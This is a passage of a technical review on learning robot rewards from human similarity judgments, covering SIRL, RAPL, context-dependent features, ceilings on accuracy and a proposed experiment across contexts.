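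The second layer has at least 9.4 million parameters, and Born and colleagues trained the model on about a million triplets. The model's gain of 7 to 10 percentage points over models without context does not show that people reweighted features. People had chosen two of the three images for their similarity to the context image, so a model with fixed weights could do well if it also received the context image and rejected the one least like it.

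Context can also produce asymmetric scores from a symmetric measure. *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)* (Albayrakoglu, 2026) uses cosine similarity to compare source texts with a target after removing the words that two of the sources share. Swapping the roles of the sources changes the score, although cosine similarity itself is symmetric.

Robot queries have no separate context image, and a study with a few thousand answers cannot support millions of parameters. A rule with a single parameter may be enough. Let vᵢ be the variance of feature i among the three trajectories in a query, and set its weight to

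wᵢ = e^(κvᵢ)

If κ is zero, all the weights are 1 and the model is symmetric with fixed distances. A positive κ gives more weight to features that vary more within the query. For the four made-up trajectories that formed a cycle earlier, the model with any positive κ predicts exactly the cyclic answers, without changing any trajectory's coordinates.

Weights also make the coordinates easier to interpret. The axes of an ordinary embedding are arbitrary because rotating them doesn't change the model's predictions. Rotation does change the predictions when coordinates have different weights in different contexts, so the axes that best fit the data can match what people attend to separately.

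The reward model should receive the unweighted coordinates, because a weight that applied when people compared three trajectories has no special relevance when the robot scores one. A feature that hardly counted in one context may also be vital in another.

### Comparing the models

A practitioner can compare three models on the same answers: squared distance alone, squared distance plus a salience bias, and squared distance with context weights. All three should use the probabilistic odd-one-out loss, so that differences in the results come from the similarity model. If a query is in the test set, all its repeats should be too, because otherwise a model could score well by remembering an answer to that query from training.

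Random queries can test the bias, but the queries reserved for consistency checks are better for testing the context weights. On a stable cycle, only the model with context weights can match all four answers. The first two models can match at most three, because they give each pair one fixed similarity, even with a bias added.

Human agreement sets a ceiling on how well any of these models can do. Born and colleagues estimated this ceiling as the average share of people who gave the most common answer. They had only one answer per display, so they grouped displays that showed the same classes of objects. This method overestimates the ceiling when there are few answers per query. If everyone guesses at random among three options, no model can be right more than 33% of the time on average, but the method gives a ceiling of 67% with two answers per query and 49% with ten.

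A more cautious method is to find the majority answer among half the participants and count how often it matches the other half's answers. This estimate tends to be too low, so the two methods together give a range for the ceiling. If a model has separate weights for each person, the ceiling should instead be based on how consistently individuals repeat their own answers.

Detecting a small difference in accuracy between two models requires many test queries. Suppose the models predict 1,000 held-out answers, and on 100 of them one model is right and the other is wrong. If the better model is right on 60 of those 100, its accuracy is only 2 percentage points higher, which is barely significant at the 5% level even if all the answers are independent. Answers from the same person usually aren't independent, so the uncertainty should be calculated by resampling people as well as queries.

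The choice of model also depends on the amount of training data. In simulations, *Comparison-Based Framework for Psychophysics* (2019) found that about 3n log₂ n anchored comparisons were enough for a meaningful embedding of n items, or roughly 2,000 for 100 items. SIRL's user study collected 1,000 odd-one-out answers, which give 2,000 comparisons. That may be enough for the symmetric model, but it leaves little data for estimating extra parameters, so a single κ is more realistic than a separate bias for every trajectory. If neither extension clearly improves held-out predictions, the symmetric model is the better choice.

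## Do rewards built on similarity judgments generalize?

Rewards built on similarity judgments have predicted preferences between new trajectories better than several alternatives. The improvement was clear in simulation and modest with real people. Nobody seems to have tested whether these rewards work in new contexts, where non-metric judgments should cause the most problems. "Generalize" can refer to at least five claims, and evidence for one is only weak evidence for the others.

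| What is new | Example | Most direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | A movement that nobody has compared, by the same robot at the same table | SIRL's simulations and user study |
| Preferences | A different trade-off between the same features | SIRL's simulations, with 20 new rewards |
| People | A user who gave no similarity answers | SIRL's user study, with each person left out in turn |
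| Contexts | A hot stove instead of a cold one | None from similarity judgments |
| Kinds of behavior | Another robot body, or a hazard missing from the training data | Related methods only |

For example, an embedding that has lost all information about noise can still rank new trajectories correctly for people who don't care about noise. It fails only when noise matters, such as when someone is asleep in the next room.

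### SIRL in simulation

Bobu and colleagues tested SIRL in two simulated environments. In GridRobot, a robot crosses a five-by-five grid that contains a laptop and two obstacles. The true features are the distances to these three objects and the robot's final angle. In JacoRobot, an arm with seven joints moves over a table near a laptop and a person. The true features are the hand's height above the table, how upright it stays, and its horizontal distances to the laptop and the person. To get varied trajectories, they took the arm's shortest paths between 10,000 random pairs of start and goal positions and bent them at up to three points.

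They trained SIRL's embedding on 100 to 1,000 similarity answers and compared it with four alternatives:

- A variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct trajectories without any human answers.
- An embedding learned from the preferences of one simulated person who weighs all the features equally.
- An embedding learned from the preferences of 10 or 50 simulated people, with a separate reward for each.
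- A random embedding, which is a network that still has its random starting weights.

The preference-based embeddings were trained on as many answers as SIRL. The researchers measured feature prediction error and preference accuracy. Feature prediction error is the mean squared error when a linear regression predicts the true features from the embedding. To measure preference accuracy, they trained a reward network on 10 to 190 preference answers for each of 20 new rewards, all weighted sums of the true features, and counted how many held-out answers the network predicted correctly.

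With 1,000 similarity answers, SIRL did better than every alternative on both measures in both environments. The arm needed far more data than the grid robot, and 100 answers were too few.

The embeddings learned from preferences did surprisingly badly, often worse than the random embedding. Dividing 1,000 answers among 50 simulated people leaves only 20 from which to learn each person's reward. Taking all 1,000 from one person risks learning features that suit only that person's reward. Bobu and colleagues suggest that preference training picks up properties that happen to correlate with the training rewards, and that this bias can be worse than starting from nothing. These results support the idea that similarity answers are a better source of features than preferences, at least when the answers are perfect.

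### SIRL with real people

For the user study, Bobu and colleagues removed the person from the arm's scene and kept two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop. They explained both to ten participants, who then answered 100 similarity queries each. Each participant then answered 100 preference queries with a scenario in mind that implied a preference. In one scenario, smoke filled the kitchen, so the arm had to stay high above the table.

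The researchers compared SIRL's embedding, trained on the pooled similarity answers, only with a random embedding, and it had about half the feature prediction error (p < 0.0001). To measure preference accuracy, they trained a reward network for each participant on 70% of that person's preference answers and tested it on the rest, over 50 splits. They also trained embeddings without one participant's similarity answers and tested them on that participant's preferences. In a third test, they used simulated preferences instead of real ones.

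| Preferences to predict | Similarity answers from | SIRL against the random embedding | Variation explained by the choice of embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, same people | All ten participants | F(1,18) = 6.02, p = 0.025 | 25% |
| Real, person left out | The other nine | F(1,18) = 4.75, p = 0.043 | 21% |
| Simulated | All ten participants | F(1,18) = 16.11, p < 0.001 | 47% |

F compares the difference between the two embeddings with the spread of scores within each, and the last column is F/(F + 18). SIRL had the higher average accuracy in all three tests, but the evidence from real preferences is weak. A Bonferroni correction for three tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.017, and only the result with simulated preferences is significant at that level.

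The test that left one person out is the best evidence that similarity answers transfer between people, and its results were almost the same as when everyone contributed. But all ten participants had heard about the same two features before they began. So the test shows that answers from nine people can train an embedding that is useful for a tenth who had the same briefing.

The comparison was also uneven, because SIRL's embedding used up to 1,000 human answers that the random embedding did not. Bobu and colleagues reasonably chose the random embedding because it had been the best realistic alternative in simulation, but the study does not show whether asking people for preferences instead would have been more useful.

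### What SIRL's tests assumed

SIRL's simulations can't show whether human similarity judgments are close enough to a distance, because the simulated person always picks the two trajectories with the closest features. This person never ignores a feature or changes its weight because of the third trajectory. The same features also determine every test reward.

This assumption would be easy to relax. The simulated person could give extra weight to whichever feature varies most within a query, or favor pairs of conspicuous trajectories. Rerunning the simulations with increasingly strong effects would show, without recruiting participants, how much distortion SIRL can tolerate before its rewards get worse.

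The user study used real judgments but did not vary the context or test the axioms. Real participants gained much less from SIRL than simulated ones. Non-metric judgments could be part of the reason, but so could the viewing angle or the difficulty of trading off two features. Noisy preference answers explain only some of the gap, since replacing them with simulated answers raised accuracy only slightly.

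Unfreezing the embedding during reward learning could bring back features lost in similarity training. When Bobu and colleagues tried this in simulation, SIRL did worse, although the other embeddings did better. SIRL likely did worse because of overfitting, since the arm's network has about 3.1 million weights and the reward stage used at most 190 answers. Freezing was also safe in simulation because the similarity answers reflected all the features the rewards used. If people overlook a feature, unfreezing the embedding might be worth the loss in accuracy, but neither the simulations nor the user study covers that case.

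### Similarity inferred from other answers

Some later methods train on triplets like SIRL's but infer them from other kinds of answers. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), which adapts a network for camera images to a person's preferences. A simulated person ranks three videos from best to worst. The best video becomes the anchor, and training moves the second-best closer to it than the worst is.

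These triplets describe similarity in reward only. If the three rewards are 10, 4 and 1, the best video differs from the second-best by 6 and from the worst by 9. The worst video can never be closer to the best than the second-best is, so a single consistent ranking always yields triplets that fit on a line. RAPL therefore avoids the problems of human similarity judgments, but it lacks SIRL's main advantage, an embedding that can serve many different rewards.

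RAPL also depends on distances more than SIRL does. It uses optimal transport to match the frames of the robot's video to those of a preferred demonstration, making the total distance between matched frames as small as possible. Each frame's reward is the negative of its contribution to that total. SIRL's reward network can stretch a coordinate that similarity training has made too small, but RAPL has no such network, so errors in its distances become errors in its reward.

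In simulation, Tian and colleagues trained a robot arm to push objects together instead of one at a time. With 150 rankings, RAPL's reward led to success in about 70% of attempts, the same as the true reward, while no alternative got much above 10%. With 25 rankings, it led to success in about 45%. RAPL also had ten expert demonstrations to match against, which the usual approach of predicting rewards directly from preferences did not use. But other image embeddings failed with the same matching method, so the training on rankings mattered.

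RAPL also transferred to another robot body. Its reward, trained on videos of one arm, had a rank correlation with the true reward of 0.59 for that arm and 0.47 for a different one. The correlations for direct preference learning were 0.38 and 0.31.

*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, by the same group, later tested RAPL with real preferences and a physical robot arm. A user ranked videos of the robot's behavior 20 times per task. The learned reward then generated 200 artificial rankings, which the researchers used to retrain the robot. The table shows the share of 15 test runs in which the robot behaved as the user wanted.

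| Task | Before retraining | RAPL, 20 rankings | Direct preference learning, 20 rankings | Direct preference learning, 60 rankings | 100 rankings labeled by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cup by its handle | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Place a fork in a bowl | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Lift a bag of chips by its edge | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A difference of 0.1 is only one or two runs, so RAPL's lead over learning from 60 rankings is not reliable for the cup or the fork. Its advantage over direct learning from the same 20 rankings is large in all three tasks. This shows that training an embedding on triplets can save human effort, although the humans provided rankings rather than similarity judgments.

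Dennler and colleagues provide better evidence about generalization to new people. Twenty-five people designed signals for a small wheeled robot by browsing thousands of videos, sounds and head movements. Each training triplet contained either two behaviors that a person had tried and one they had passed over, or one tried and two passed over. Another 42 people then ranked behaviors, five at a time.

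Features from these triplets, combined with an autoencoder, predicted the new people's choices best for videos and sounds. For head movements, no method was significantly better than random features. The researchers also fitted linear rewards to features of five sizes for each type of signal. Some version of their method performed best in 13 of these 15 cases. That version used the triplets alone in only one case and combined them with one of two kinds of autoencoder in the other 12.

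Unlike Bobu and colleagues, the researchers did not have to tell participants what to care about, because the participants chose freely. But training on these triplets treats the sounds a person passes over as alike, which is doubtful, since someone may pass over one because it is too loud and another because it is too gloomy. Dennler and colleagues did not collect similarity judgments for comparison, so we don't know which source of triplets is better.

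### New contexts

A change in the robot's situation can change the reward itself. In an example from *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025), the robot's distance from a stove matters a lot when the stove is hot and not at all when it is cold, although the owner values safety equally in both cases.

Suppose h is 1 if the stove is hot and 0 if it is cold, and c is 1 if the robot is close to it and 0 if not. The reward is −hc, so only being close to a hot stove is bad. An embedding with h and c as its coordinates has sufficient features. But a linear reward R on those coordinates always satisfies

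R(hot, close) + R(cold, far) = R(hot, far) + R(cold, close)

The true rewards on the left add up to −1, and those on the right add up to 0. A linear reward therefore can't express this preference. A network can, but it has to learn from preference answers how heat and distance interact, and learn it again for every new reward. If the recorded states don't include the stove's heat, no reward on top of the embedding can take it into account.

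Forsey-Smerek and colleagues instead teach the interaction once. They start from known features, show a person two states, and ask in which one the robot better respects a single named feature, such as distance from the stove. The person can also say the two are equal. A network trained on these answers learns an adjusted feature, which in the example would be the product hc. Rewards can then be weighted sums of adjusted features.

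In three simulated tasks, the adjusted features predicted ten new rewards up to 15% better than embeddings learned from preferences when only 5 to 10 preference answers were available. The gains were largest when the context affected only one feature and all 100 training queries concerned it, a setup that assumes the user knows which feature that is. With three affected features and 300 queries, the advantage was smaller.

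Twelve people also taught the system how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how a stove's heat should affect the distance from the stove. They rated the adjusted features as closer to their preferences than the original ones, and the ratings leveled off between 50 and 100 queries. Six participants shared one general pattern for sharp utensils, while the other six described five variations of it. An embedding trained on pooled similarity answers would average over these differences.

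This work shows that context can strongly affect rewards and that people can teach those effects. It does not test similarity judgments, and its test contexts were not entirely new, because the simulated training and test states came from the same random pool.

There also appears to be no published test of whether people's similarity judgments of robot trajectories satisfy symmetry and the triangle inequality, or whether they contain cycles. The closest experiments had other aims. Victor and colleagues tested the axioms on textures, gray disks and faces. Born and colleagues varied the context of similarity judgments, but they used photographs and predicted further similarity judgments instead of rewards. Uprety and colleagues looked for order effects in language models' own ratings of countries, so their results don't show how people compare the behavior of AI systems.

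### New kinds of behavior

Preference accuracy on random trajectories can hide a dangerous gap in a reward. Suppose 2% of trajectories pass over a laptop's keyboard and the reward ignores this. In about 4% of random pairs, exactly one trajectory passes over the keyboard. The reward gets roughly half of those pairs right by luck, so its accuracy drops by only about 2 percentage points. But a planner that searches for the highest-reward trajectory may choose the path over the keyboard every time if that path is the shortest.

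SIRL's published tests measure only how well the learned rewards rank trajectories from the original pool. Tian and colleagues also trained robots to maximize the learned reward, which tests it on behaviors that were rare or absent in the training data. A similarity-based reward should have to pass the same kind of test.

Evidence on unfamiliar behavior also comes from text. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) wrote 50 short descriptions of morally relevant actions. People rated how similar the actions were and scored them on ten values, including honesty and fairness. They also obtained similarities for every pair of actions from a range of language models. Using one model's similarities at a time, a simple learning program learned people's scores for 25 of the actions by trial and error, then chose among the other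 25 without further feedback.

The closer a model's similarities were to people's, the better the program chose among both familiar and unfamiliar actions. The exception was an action's difficulty, for which the program's choices among unfamiliar actions were not significantly better. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty depends too much on the individual. As expected, human-like similarity didn't help in a control test that rewarded the program for the length of the description.

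These results are correlations across existing language models, and a model with more human-like similarities may be better in other ways too. The program used only symmetric similarities, so the experiment can't show whether asymmetry in people's judgments would have mattered.

Wynn and colleagues' mathematical analysis is useful for designing queries. Their learner predicts the score of a new action from the scores of familiar ones, giving more weight to similar actions. In the simplest case, two familiar actions have scores y₁ and y₂, measured from the average. The new action has similarity s to both, and the familiar actions have similarity t to each other. The prediction is then

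ŷ = s(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + t)

With scores of 20 and 40, s = 0.6 and t = 0.5, the prediction is 24. Underestimating s by 0.1 lowers the prediction to 20, while overestimating t by 0.1 lowers it only to 22.5. Errors in the similarity between old and new behaviors change the prediction more than errors of the same size in the similarity among old behaviors.

SIRL learns rewards with a neural network, so this is only a rough guide. It suggests that similarity queries should compare trajectories like those in preference queries with unfamiliar ones, such as movements around a new object or by a different arm. Queries that compare only familiar trajectories provide no direct data on how these relate to unfamiliar ones, and those similarities matter more.

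### Rivals that don't need similarity answers

Researchers can also learn features without collecting any human feedback beyond preferences. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict what happens after each action and built the reward on its internal features. They point out that SIRL requires extra human feedback.

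When the learning method included a movement-prediction task, a two-legged walking robot reached 66% of the performance it would have had with the true reward, using 50 simulated preference answers. Without that task, the same method reached 21% with 50 answers and needed 500 to reach 74%. Results were more mixed on object-handling tasks. In the button-pressing task, one version of the method failed completely and the other raised performance from 37% to 49%. Features that predict movement well may not include what people care about, but movement prediction is a stronger alternative to similarity judgments than the autoencoder that SIRL beat.

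If the features are already known, a handful of preference answers may be enough to learn a reward. In *CRED* (2026), participants answered six preference queries per task to teach a robot arm how to weigh four known features, such as how much of its path lay above electronics. The method that generated the queries also varied the scene to make them more informative. In the tabletop task, the learned rewards had a median correlation of 0.97 with the true reward, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two other ways of choosing queries. Similarity queries are therefore worth the effort mainly when designers don't know the features in advance.

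### A decisive experiment

The missing experiment would collect similarity judgments in several contexts, train an embedding on those from some contexts, and test rewards built on it in the others. It should compare the embedding with features learned from the same number of preference queries.

A robot arm could perform the same set of movements in six contexts that differ only in what participants hear about the situation. In one the mug is full, in another someone is asleep nearby, and in others the stove is hot, the cargo is fragile, smoke hangs over the table, or a child is sitting at it. Participants should not hear which features matter. The procedure would have four steps:

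1. One group answers odd-one-out queries in all six contexts, and another group answers the same number of preference queries.
2. The researchers set one context aside and train an embedding on each group's answers from the other five. The embedding learned from preferences should have a separate reward for each person and context, because a single pooled reward would lose features.
3. New participants answer 100 preference queries in the remaining context. The researchers learn each person's reward from 70 of the answers, once on each embedding, and test it on the other 30.
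4. They repeat this with each context set aside in turn.

"Equally many" can mean equal numbers of answers or equal effort. If each clip lasts 10 seconds, watching the clips for 1,000 similarity queries takes 8.3 hours, enough time for 1,500 preference queries. The researchers should report both comparisons. They should also include an embedding learned by predicting the robot's movements, and test every embedding both frozen and unfrozen.

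Training one more embedding on similarity answers from all six contexts, with the same total number of answers, would isolate the effect of context. If its rewards are clearly more accurate in the sixth context than those of the embedding trained on five, then people's similarity judgments depend on context in a way that matters for rewards. If the two are equally accurate, context may still affect the judgments, but the features learned from five contexts work just as well in the sixth.

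The researchers should also reserve some similarity queries for counting cycles, so they can check whether contexts with more cycles yield less accurate rewards. This would test directly whether violations of the metric model are related to reward quality, which no study described here does.

The experiment would have to be larger than SIRL's. Suppose one embedding is 5 percentage points more accurate on average, and its advantage varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points. Detecting this with 80% power would take about 34 new participants, or roughly six in each of six contexts. Ten participants would be enough only to detect an advantage of about 10 points or more. Using six contexts instead of four would also reduce the probability that one of two equally good methods wins in every context by chance, from about one in eight to one in 32.

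Finally, the arm should carry out the trajectory that each learned reward ranks highest, and the new participants should judge the results. The full set of movements should include a few rare hazards that nobody mentions in advance, because a reward that ignores them could still do well on the 30 test answers.
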